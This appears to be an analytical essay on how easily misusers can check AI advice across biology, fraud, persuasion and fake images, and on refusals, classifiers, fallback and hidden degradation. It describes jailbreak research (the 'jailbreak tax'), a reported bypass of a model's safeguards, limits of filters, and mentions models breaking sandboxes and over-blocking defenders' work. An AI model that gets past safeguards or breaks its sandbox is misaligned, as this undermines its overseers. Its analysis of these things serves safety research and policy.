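Novices can end up with worse answers by trying to check a model's advice. Most participants with models (83%) tried to verify answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared the answers of different models. Suppose a model gives the novice baker the right advice 60% of the time. He rejects 30% of its answers, equally often whether they are right or wrong, and replaces them with guesses that are right 5% of the time. His accuracy falls to about 44%, compared with 60% if he had followed the model every time. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better.

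The largest gain in the study came in a programming task, where average scores rose from 17% to 78%. Part of the reason may be that a person can run a program and see at once whether it fails, though models' general progress in programming is another. At the other extreme, models gave no advantage on a long design task, where novices with a model scored 53% and the internet group scored 58%. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, so the internet group already had much of what a model could have told them. That result is less certain because of an omission in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models.

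The two studies can't be compared directly, because they used different people and different tasks, but there is a plausible explanation for the large gain at a desk and the modest one in the laboratory. A right answer completed the task in the computer study, and the researchers had the answer key, whereas a novice in the laboratory had to recognize a right answer, carry it out and combine it with other right answers. Benchmarks for models don't test those steps. According to METR's essay, one of the models that Active Site's participants used, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

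Hong and colleagues also note that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter. Novices may not know which details those are, or what to ask next when an answer is incomplete. They therefore have a lower success rate with the same model, and they are also worse at judging its answers.

### How long the protection lasts

About half of the model users who requested materials in the DNA task ended up with a workable plan. If a newer model gets that plan right nearly every time, even in reply to a vague question, the novice's inability to judge it no longer matters much. The difficulty of checking advice protected against misuse at that step in 2025 only because the models were unreliable. Developers are trying to make them more reliable, since honest biologists also want correct advice.

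Models might also supply the check that novices lack. Asking a second model for its opinion is a weak test, because models share many of their errors. Showing a model the result of an experiment is more promising, because the result contains information about what happened. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI built it because the charts and images selected for scientific papers may be clearer than what scientists see on an ordinary day. The company reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, as well as areas where models still fall short. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model users never uploaded an image, so later novices could get more of this help by asking for it.

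A model that reads results well would shorten the search for a mistake, but it wouldn't speed up the experiment or remove the danger of discovery. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that covert weapons programs usually organize their work to avoid detection, which makes it harder for people to learn from one another. The prospect of an inspection has led some programs to stop work for a time, move equipment or possibly destroy part of their stock. These obstacles to checking depend on secrecy and physical work, so they should last longer than the protection that comes from bad advice.

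A misuser with training in biology can reject many wrong suggestions without testing them in the lab, ask better questions and recognize a failing experiment early. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, however, that experience with one biological agent transfers poorly to another and that experts still have to test what a model tells them. Even so, a trained person who is new to a particular problem can judge some of the advice, so an unreliable model may help him more than it helps a beginner.

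Active Site's trial can't show how large that effect is, because all its participants were novices. In METR's essay, Righetti argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, though he expects these to be considerably harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Until such trials exist, the best laboratory evidence on uplift comes from novices, the group against whom the difficulty of checking answers protects best.

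## Fraud, persuasion and fake images, and the domains compared

Some misusers work on people rather than software or living cells, and they learn from those people's reactions whether a model's answer was good. A reaction may take seconds or months, and it may have nothing to do with what the misuser did.

### Fake images

Suppose a woman wants a picture of her grandmother's dog in a chef's hat for a birthday card. In the first picture an image model makes, the dog has five legs, which she notices at once. If one picture in ten is good enough, she has a 65% chance of getting a good one within ten tries, and looking at all ten takes her a minute.

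Someone passing off a fake as a photograph has to judge whether other people will believe it, which is only slightly harder. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort real photographs from AI-generated ones. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and took about seven seconds per image. People did much better in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), with 80.4% accuracy on fake portraits from ChatGPT-4o and 88.9% on those from Google's Imagen 3. The choice of images probably explains part of the difference, since Pavão picked difficult cases. A careful forger would also pick the most convincing image out of many, so people's accuracy on a careful forger's images may be closer to 54%.

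The forger can run much the same test as the researchers by showing the picture to a few acquaintances. This can show that somebody will believe the picture, but it is harder to find out whether anyone who might examine it will find the fault. A picture meant for people scrolling through a news feed only has to fool some of them, but forged evidence in a lawsuit has to get past the other side's experts.

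Fake images are getting harder for ordinary viewers to spot. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which concerns synthetic legal evidence, cites earlier studies in which people's detection rates fell substantially for images from more advanced generators. People also overestimate their own ability to spot fakes. Detection software, however, is improving. The portrait comparison found that the best AI models now detect fakes better than young adults do, although the models' confidence is a poorer guide to their accuracy. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection "a moving target". This affects forgers too, because a published picture stays available, and a fake that passes every test today may fail one next year.

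### Fraudulent messages

A fraudster can check whether a message works by sending it and seeing who responds, much as a choir can compare two concert invitations by sending each to half its mailing list and counting the replies.

A large experiment of this kind tested phishing, in which a message tricks people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Some received a generic email, and others received one tailored to information about them from a web search. The links led to a harmless page with advice.

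| Email | Number sent | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by an expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by an AI model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization by AI almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because the personalized emails went only to employees with information online, while most generic emails went to employees without any. Among small groups who did have information online, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, so personalization itself may have less than doubled the rate. Other conditions may have made the effect look smaller, since the university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers used small models that could run on their own computer.

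The expert's emails worked more than twice as well as the models' emails, but each took seven minutes to research and write, or about half an hour of work per click. The AI-personalized emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. When attempts are this cheap and success is this easy to see, the cost per success matters more than the success rate.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 12% for the control emails, 54% for both expert-written and fully automated emails, and 56% when a person helped the model. With about 25 people per group, one click changes a rate by about four percentage points, so this is good evidence that tailored emails beat the control emails but weak evidence that AI equals an expert.

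A fraudster could have measured all these click rates, since the server behind a link records each visit. Fraudsters can also measure things that most researchers are not allowed to. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate AI-written emails for credibility and suspicion, because testing the emails on their intended targets would have raised serious ethical concerns. Ratings are a weaker check than clicks, which are a weaker check than payments.

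Researchers can study scam payments safely by simulating the buyers. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had ten AI models play a dishonest seller on an online marketplace, in 1,200 conversations with buyers played by the same model. The researchers classified each conversation by what happened to the buyer's money and compared their labels with those of human coders. A real fraudster would only have to look at a bank balance to see whether the scam had worked. Only one of the four kinds of buyer stopped the scam, and not reliably. However, simulated buyers can't show how often real people would pay.

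A fraudster can test a message only by sending it to someone who might report it, whereas an attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the software. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyzed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 employees received between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.47% of them and reported 5.62%. If reports are independent, an email sent to 12 such employees has a 50% chance of being reported at least once, and one sent to 100 is almost certain to be reported. People at home probably report less often because they have no security department to report to.

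### Influence campaigns

The choir now wants to know whether a leaflet makes townspeople more willing to pay for a new concert hall. Nobody replies to a leaflet, so it has to survey people who received one and people who didn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ between the two groups, by the usual standard of statistical significance, it needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

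people in each group, where *p* is the average share who say yes. Comparing two invitations that 10% and 4% of people answer takes about 290 people per version. Detecting a rise in support for the hall from 50% to 51% takes 40,000 per group, which is more people than many towns have.

Persuasion is easier to detect when its effect is large, and AI models can have large effects in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI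 moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI's advantage disappeared when the model had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters.

The debaters couldn't tell how persuasive they had been, because nobody told them how the ratings had changed. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 43 of them that information for each earlier conversation and showed them what the AI would have said. After about eight hours of this coaching, the debaters were 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation is a noisy test of an argument, so even accurate feedback may teach a persuader little.

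An operator who surveyed people immediately after a conversation would also overestimate its lasting effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In another of the experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI model or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence. A fundraiser can count donations but needs a control group to know how many people would have given anyway. Somebody trying to change public opinion needs one too, because opinions change all the time for other reasons. A fraudster doesn't need one, because nobody sends money to a fake seller without being tricked.

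Conversations in ordinary use are much less persuasive than these. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

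Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero on this question. They found a very small effect, at the edge of statistical significance, only when they combined three questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 1 point on the single question, they would have needed about 37,000 participants instead of the 2,566 who finished.

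The chatbot rarely had a chance to make its case. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw the subject come up, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Timing may also explain part of the gap between the covert and open effects, since the open conversation came just before the final questions. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times its overall size, but still less than a third of the open effect.

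A company that runs a chatbot could repeat most of this experiment on its own users by giving the chatbot different instructions for random groups and counting how often a subject comes up. But it would still have to survey users about their opinions, and even the researchers' weekly surveys detected no effect. Usage records could also mislead the company. Participants in the covert group used the chatbot as much as the others did, but in the final survey they rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. An outside group that posts on social media has a harder task, because it can't randomly choose who sees its posts or easily question the people who did.

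An influence campaign can do harm even when its effect is hard to measure. Unlike a failed laboratory procedure, which produces nothing, the campaign still reaches its audience, and Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. The operator mainly loses the ability to improve the campaign, since without a usable check they can't tell which of two arguments works better.

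### The domains compared

The table gives rough values for a misuser without special resources.

| Harmful use | Time a check takes | Skill it needs | Cost of a failed try | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploit, on a private copy | Seconds | Little, once the copy is running | Almost nothing | Only to the company that supplies the model |
| Fraud by message | Hours or days | None | A few cents | Small per message, but it adds up |
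| Fake image | Seconds | None for casual viewers, more for expert ones | Almost nothing | Little before publication |
| Influence campaign | Months, if a check is possible at all | Survey research | Months of wages | Grows with the number of posts |
| Biological work on a computer | Seconds for a program, far longer for a design that needs a laboratory test | Some training, or years for a complex design | Little | Mainly to the companies that supply the tools |
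| Biological work in a laboratory | Days or weeks | Months of practice to see a failure, often years to explain it | Materials, weeks of work and possible infection | Purchases, premises and accidents |
| Chemical weapons | Hours or days | Training in chemistry | Materials and possible injury | Purchases, premises and accidents |

The entries for chemical weapons are based on general features of chemistry, not on trials with novices. Chemicals behave more predictably than living cells, so a trained person can usually interpret a result sooner. But testing the product means handling something made to injure people.

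Checks that run entirely on the misuser's own computer tend to be quick, cheap and private. Testing a fraud takes no skill but isn't private, because the misuser has to try it on a stranger, and each attempt is itself the offense. Email providers, banks and marketplaces therefore have a chance to notice even the first trial of a new message, whereas a browser maker doesn't find out about an exploit that someone tests at home.

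The slowest checks are slow for different reasons. Laboratory checks take time because they depend on living cells, while checks on an influence campaign are slow because the results are noisy. An operator can reduce that noise by paying for larger surveys, which a government can afford more easily than a small group can.

More reliable models would also weaken the protection in some rows more than in others. Wrong advice stopped many novices in the Active Site trial, so more accurate models would remove part of the protection in the laboratory row. In persuasion, models' first attempts already beat champion debaters. Better models can't remove much protection there, because the remaining obstacles are reaching people and measuring the effect.

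### Plans with easy and hard steps

Most real plans combine steps from more than one row. Suppose a café's success depends on nine things the owner can test in advance, such as the rent and the coffee, and on whether customers come, which she can't test. If each of the nine has a 95% chance of being right and customers have a 20% chance of coming, the café succeeds about 13% of the time. Testing the nine things and retrying once when one fails raises this to just under 20%, and further testing can't raise it above 20%. Advice that raised the chance of customers coming to 40% would double that limit. A biological design that passes every test on a computer is limited in the same way by the laboratory work still to come.

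The Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, ran an influence campaign of this kind, which researchers named Doppelganger. The contractor copied the websites of well-known newspapers, planted invented stories on the copies and posted comments to attract readers. Laine and Morozova (2024), who examined its leaked files, found quotas and careful counts of its output, including 33.9 million comments in four months. The contractor could check each of these steps in a spreadsheet, but it couldn't check that way whether anybody had changed their mind.

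The disinformation historian Thomas Rid, who also studied the files, says in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024) that both the operators and outsiders had difficulty measuring the effect. The contractor instead showed its Kremlin funders how much attention it had received. One file listed 163 press reports about its work, most of which were useful as advertising. Rid describes similar behavior in the Cold War, when people overstated how easily they could show an effect and later admitted doing so partly for money and promotions.

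The contractor set at least one target for public opinion. According to pdjukes, in *'Engineering Human Souls'*, it defined success in Germany as the far-right party AfD reaching 20% in the polls. The AfD won 20.8% of the vote in the February 2025 federal election, but German voters had many other reasons to choose the party, so the result doesn't show whether the contractor contributed. Newer leaked documents mention opinion-tracking systems, according to Jewish World Review. Tracking shows that opinion has moved, but it doesn't show why without a comparison group.

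Some outsiders made a similar mistake. Pamment and Tsurtsumia's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a study of more than 3,000 of the leaked documents, concluded that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact. Cheap AI-written text would let such a contractor post more comments, but it wouldn't help the contractor measure whether they worked.

Romance scams follow the opposite pattern, with early steps that are hard to check and a last step that is easy to check. A stranger builds up affection over days or weeks and then asks for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) had people chat for seven days without telling them that some of their partners were AI agents. At the end, 46% did what the AI partner asked, compared with 18% for human partners. The study also measured trust with questionnaires. A fraudster could hardly send these to a victim, but can judge whether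 the scam worked by whether the victim pays.

When a target refuses after a week of messages, the fraudster learns little about which message went wrong, but can make up for this by running many conversations at once. Today's scam operations rely on trafficked or coerced workers who each manage dozens of conversations, and AI agents could remove that limit. With enough conversations running in parallel, a week-long check delays the first result but hardly slows the search after that. Laboratory experiments can also run in parallel, but each needs its own materials and attention, and a campaign aimed at one election gets a single try.

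## Refusals and blocking filters

A person who asks a model for help needs to know whether they got an answer and whether it is right. When the model refuses, they know immediately and without effort that they got no answer. With a model that refuses every question about fruit trees, the man with the apple tree would know within seconds that he had no advice, and he could ask again, try another model or borrow the library's book. If he eventually got a page of advice, the earlier refusals would give him no reason to trust it less, and he would still need most of a year to find out whether it was right.

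What refusals cost him is the time he spends asking again. Suppose a share *r* of requests gets an answer, each request takes time *g*, each check takes time *c*, and an answer is right with chance *p*. The user needs 1/*p* answers on average and 1/*r* requests for each of them, so the average total is

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{g}{r}+c\right)$$

If the model refuses nine requests in ten, the chess club's treasurer needs 55 minutes on average to get a right formula, instead of 10. The same refusals also cost the man with the tree 45 minutes, but he was going to wait five years anyway. Refusals that merely cause delay therefore matter least where checks are slow. (The formula assumes that each request has an independent chance of getting through. If a filter blocks every request for the same thing, *r* is zero and neither user gets anywhere.)

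### How a slow check could make refusals stronger

There is nevertheless an argument that refusals protect more where checking is costly:

1. A user who gets past a safeguard may receive a poorer answer than the model would normally give.
2. If checking is costly, the user can't see that the answer is poorer.
3. The user therefore acts on it, and the attempt fails later, after they have spent time and money on it.

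The argument doesn't work for software exploits, because anyone can run a poor exploit, see it fail and ask for another. It fits a novice in a laboratory much better. It also covers a novice who gives up on the blocked model and asks a weaker one, because they can't spot the weaker model's extra mistakes.

A late failure wastes more of the misuser's time and resources than a refusal does, but it isn't always safer for other people. For example, a homeowner who follows bad wiring advice may start a fire that spreads to the house next door.

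### The jailbreak tax

Researchers have tested whether getting past a safeguard really makes answers worse. They call the loss the jailbreak tax, which is the share of a model's accuracy that disappears when someone bypasses its safeguards:

$$T = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{bypass}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here *A*<sub>base</sub> is the model's normal accuracy and *A*<sub>bypass</sub> is its accuracy after the bypass. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% after a bypass, the tax is 25%.

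Nikolić, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich introduced this measure in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). They calculated accuracy after a bypass using only the questions the model answered, and separately reported how often it answered. A bypass can therefore have a high answer rate but low accuracy.

They couldn't measure the tax on harmful questions, because judging the answers takes an expert and they had no unrestricted version of the models for comparison. Instead, they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, many of them school math problems. They instructed some Llama models not to answer and trained others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the problems in menacing terms so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. Because the new wording might have confused the model, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept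 only the problems the model solved in that form.

They then tried eight ways of getting past the refusals. The largest relative loss of accuracy was 92%, in mathematics, enough to cut an accuracy of 94% to less than 8%. But some bypasses barely reduced accuracy, so the models had kept their ability even while refusing. How often a bypass produced an answer didn't predict how good the answers were. Larger models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and harder problems didn't lead to larger losses. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%. That is probably a better guide to commercial models than the 92%, because Haiku's refusals came from its ordinary safety training.

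Some of the wrong answers looked convincing. After a bypass, a model explained its reasoning in detail on a word problem about shipments and arrived at 7 kilograms, when the right answer was 20.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (May 2026), found that the average loss on harmless biology questions fell from 33.1% for the weaker Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting, although an early test on a longer task showed a 40% loss. The table shows how losses of these sizes would affect the treasurer and the man with the apple tree, if one answer in five is right to begin with and the model never refuses.

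| Loss of accuracy | Treasurer, one-minute checks | Apple tree, one-year checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 5 years |
| 7.7% | 11 minutes | 5.4 years |
| 33.1% | 15 minutes | 7.5 years |
| 92% | 2 hours | 62.5 years |

The argument is right that a poor answer does more damage where checks are slow, since the treasurer can tolerate even the largest loss and the man with the tree can't. But a loss of 7.7% delays him by only about five months. An attacker also needs only one bypass with a small loss, so the average across many bypasses overstates the protection.

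Small losses in accuracy matter more in long plans. If every step of the earlier thirty-step plan loses 7.7% of its accuracy, the plan's chance of success without tests falls from 21% to 2%. For a user who can test each step and retry once, the same loss lowers the chance from 93% to 63%. A small jailbreak tax can therefore protect against long plans that nobody can test along the way, if the safeguards cover most of the steps. If only three of the thirty steps require a bypass, the untested plan still works 17% of the time.

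How easily a user notices the loss depends on their skill. Anthropic accounts for this in a draft scale for rating how serious a bypass is. A bypass scores lower if only some of its many outputs work and an expert has to pick those out, because the attacker still has to supply the judgment that the model was supposed to replace. But the scale covers only cybersecurity, where attackers can often run the outputs instead of judging them, so the lower score would make more sense for laboratory biology.

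### What the user could get elsewhere

A refusal protects only to the extent that the user can't get an equally good answer elsewhere. The safeguards seem to have stopped few people in the computer-based biology study. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of the participants with access to models reported little difficulty, but in the body of the paper they write only that these people gave no indication of any, so the figure would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it. The participants were also answering test questions, not asking for help with an attack, which may have triggered the safeguards less often.

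They could also choose between several models, so a refusal from one didn't have to stop them. Scale Labs, which helped run the study, concludes that refusals are easy to recognize and get around. A misuser can also download an open-weight model, whose files the developer has published, and run it on their own computer, where no company's filter screens the requests.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypassed model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The export controls raised the question of what weaker models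 could already do.

Anthropic then tested weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other laboratories could repeat such a test fairly easily because exploits are quick to check. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

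The baseline also changes over time, and Anthropic accounts for this in its draft scale. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but one that leads a model to it today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

Refusals are still useful when weaker models will answer, because those models' answers are less often right, which matters a great deal to someone who can't check them. Someone developing exploits can make up for much of the difference by trying repeatedly, but a novice in a laboratory can't, so a refusal hinders the novice more.

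### What filters miss

Developers add classifiers because trained refusals are fairly shallow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that safety training changes how a model behaves without removing what it can do. The Zurich results fit this, since some bypasses restored almost all of the models' accuracy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags those that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. In Anthropic's test, the filter caught practically all of the harmful examples.

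No such test can show that nothing gets through, because that is a claim about every possible input. Ball and colleagues showed in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that a filter with less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful request. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to bypasses.

Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. Someone who fools the classifier slightly will usually get only something from this margin, such as routine defensive work, rather than anything dangerous. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon case. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

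After the Amazon report, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Where the line runs in security work

Most security skills are dual use, meaning attackers and defenders both need them. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, and the table shows how it intended Fable 5's classifiers to treat each in the summer of 2026.

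| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defenses by attacking them | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many, block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

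Security professionals do high-risk work every day with their clients' permission. A classifier can't easily determine from the request whether the client agreed, so Anthropic blocks such work for users it hasn't vetted.

Finding flaws was the hardest activity to classify. Anthropic's first rule for Fable 5 blocked searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. That rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

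Anthropic introduced a simpler rule with Claude Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 follows it too. Any user may search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine code that a computer runs. The reasoning is that a company normally has the source code of its own software, while an outside attacker often has only the binary.

The rule only roughly separates attackers from legitimate users. Anyone can read the source code of open-source programs such as PHP, so attackers can search it with Fable 5.1 just as the maintainers can. A hospital that wants to examine a program it bought may have only the binary, and the filter then blocks its request. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries, but blocks these requests because attackers make them more often.

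Both the permitted search and the blocked exploit can help an attacker, but the exploit is easier for the attacker to check. A list of suspected flaws may contain many false ones, as the maintainers of curl found, so somebody has to sort it, while a working exploit needs no sorting. Anthropic's policy also allows the model to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, so maintainers can still get the kind of quick test that the PHP team asks for.

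For exploits, the defense depends almost entirely on the filter, because slightly worse answers will barely slow an attacker down. A filter for laboratory biology can let slightly more through, since a novice who gets past it still can't judge the advice. But a single success there could do far more harm, which is a good reason not to rely on this leeway.

### What false positives cost defenders

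Misusers are rare, so most of the requests a filter blocks come from honest people. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The rate may be very different for security engineers and biologists, whose ordinary questions resemble the ones the filter is designed to catch. An engineer might see several blocks a day even if a novelist never sees one.

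Anthropic knew its biology filters would frustrate biologists, but accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring riskier fields such as virology and toxicology. In security, Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5 did. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is more capable than Opus 5.

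Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous model in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are equally strong. If so, more than half of the previous model's blocks in those tests did not improve safety.

An honest user at least learns at once that the filter has blocked their request, and can look for help elsewhere. On most interfaces, they still get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.2. Anthropic also invites organizations doing security or biomedical work to apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Small open-source projects probably benefit least from this option, because they may have nobody to handle an application.

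False positives can undo a filter's protection. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the attacker finds 5% of them, the defender repairs 90%, and the attacker has a 39% chance of finding at least one unrepaired flaw. Suppose a filter halves the share that the attacker finds, but its false positives slow the defender, who now repairs only 80%. The attacker's chance is still 39%, because each flaw is half as likely to be found but twice as likely to be unrepaired. If the attacker switches to an equally good unfiltered model and finds 5% again, the chance rises to 63%.

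These figures are invented, and nobody has published measurements of how much blocked requests slow real defenders. But the example shows why it makes sense to let everyone search source code for flaws. Defenders have to find nearly all of a program's flaws before the repairs protect it, so a filter that interrupts their search does more harm than one that blocks requests to write exploits.

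## Degraded answers, announced and hidden

A developer can also let a flagged request through but give it a worse answer. Suppose a classifier flags the man with the apple tree. He might get his page of pruning advice from a weaker model, with a notice saying so, which is called fallback. If he gets the same page without the notice, that is hidden degradation. The developer might also have the model give him false advice by putting one of the cuts in the wrong place. Or the developer might have left gardening books out of the model's training, so that it gives everyone poor pruning advice, whether or not a classifier flags them.

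If he is told that the answer has been degraded, he knows that he should borrow the library's book, but otherwise he may follow bad advice for a year before he finds out.

### Fallback in practice

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack, but it added safeguards as a precaution. One safeguard routes requests that look like suspicious security work to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warned developers and security professionals that the safeguards might affect their work while the company adjusted its classifiers. On its API, OpenAI can go further and temporarily withdraw a customer's access to certain models. The customer's requests then return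 an error code that names the cybersecurity policy.

According to its system card, Anthropic's Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026). On the website and in the apps, the switch is automatic and a notice names the model that answered. In the API, the system blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can turn on automatic fallback.

A stronger model could do some of the early work before a filter triggers and a weaker model takes over. When Anthropic ran Fable 5's security filter on ExploitBench, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, out of a possible 300.

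Fallback also affects people doing ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Fable 5 fell back in 20.9% of trials and scored 84.3%. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Falling back in a fifth of trials removed more than two-thirds of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. The filter may have interrupted the tasks where that advantage was largest, but differences of a few points could also be partly chance.

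A weaker model isn't necessarily more cautious. In September Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks turned on and found slightly worse behavior on several measures, because the replacement models were less well aligned. But they were also less able to give dangerous help.

### How much a weaker model slows an attacker

Anthropic's Firefox exploit test shows how many extra tries fallback adds for someone who can check answers perfectly. The average number of tries needed for one success is one divided by the success rate.

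| Model | Trials with a working exploit | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 11.4 |

If each try takes an hour, a user who has to work with Opus 4.8 needs about eleven hours instead of one. Fallback slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. A similar drop in quality would be far more serious for the man with the apple tree, who would wait eleven years on average instead of one.

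Eleven tries is only a rough estimate, because some crashes are much harder to exploit than others. Anthropic ran five trials on each of 50 groups of crashes, so Opus 4.8's 22 successes in 250 trials could all have come from five groups. In that case, an attacker with a crash from one of those groups would need barely more than one try on average, while an attacker with any other crash might never succeed.

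The estimate also leaves out Opus 4.8's own safeguards. Anthropic directs people who do dual-use security work to a verification program for that model, so an ordinary user who falls back to it may be blocked again. The scores measure what the models can do, and most users can't get that much from them.

How well fallback works depends heavily on the replacement model. In June, Anthropic said fallback went to its most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8. By September it had released Opus 5, but it kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for security requests and used Opus 5 only when it tested fallback for biology and AI research. If security requests had gone to an unrestricted Opus 5, the average number of tries would have been about two, and fallback would have lost most of its effect on exploits within three months.

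### The Fable 5 episode

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it used visible fallback for security and biology requests but hidden degradation for requests about building frontier AI. *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) preserves the system card's original wording, which listed pretraining pipelines, systems for training models across many machines, and AI chip design as examples of such work. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

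According to the card, Anthropic could modify the prompt, shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adjust its behavior with a small amount of extra training. Early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which Anthropic treated as a possible sign of distress. Anthropic reported no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

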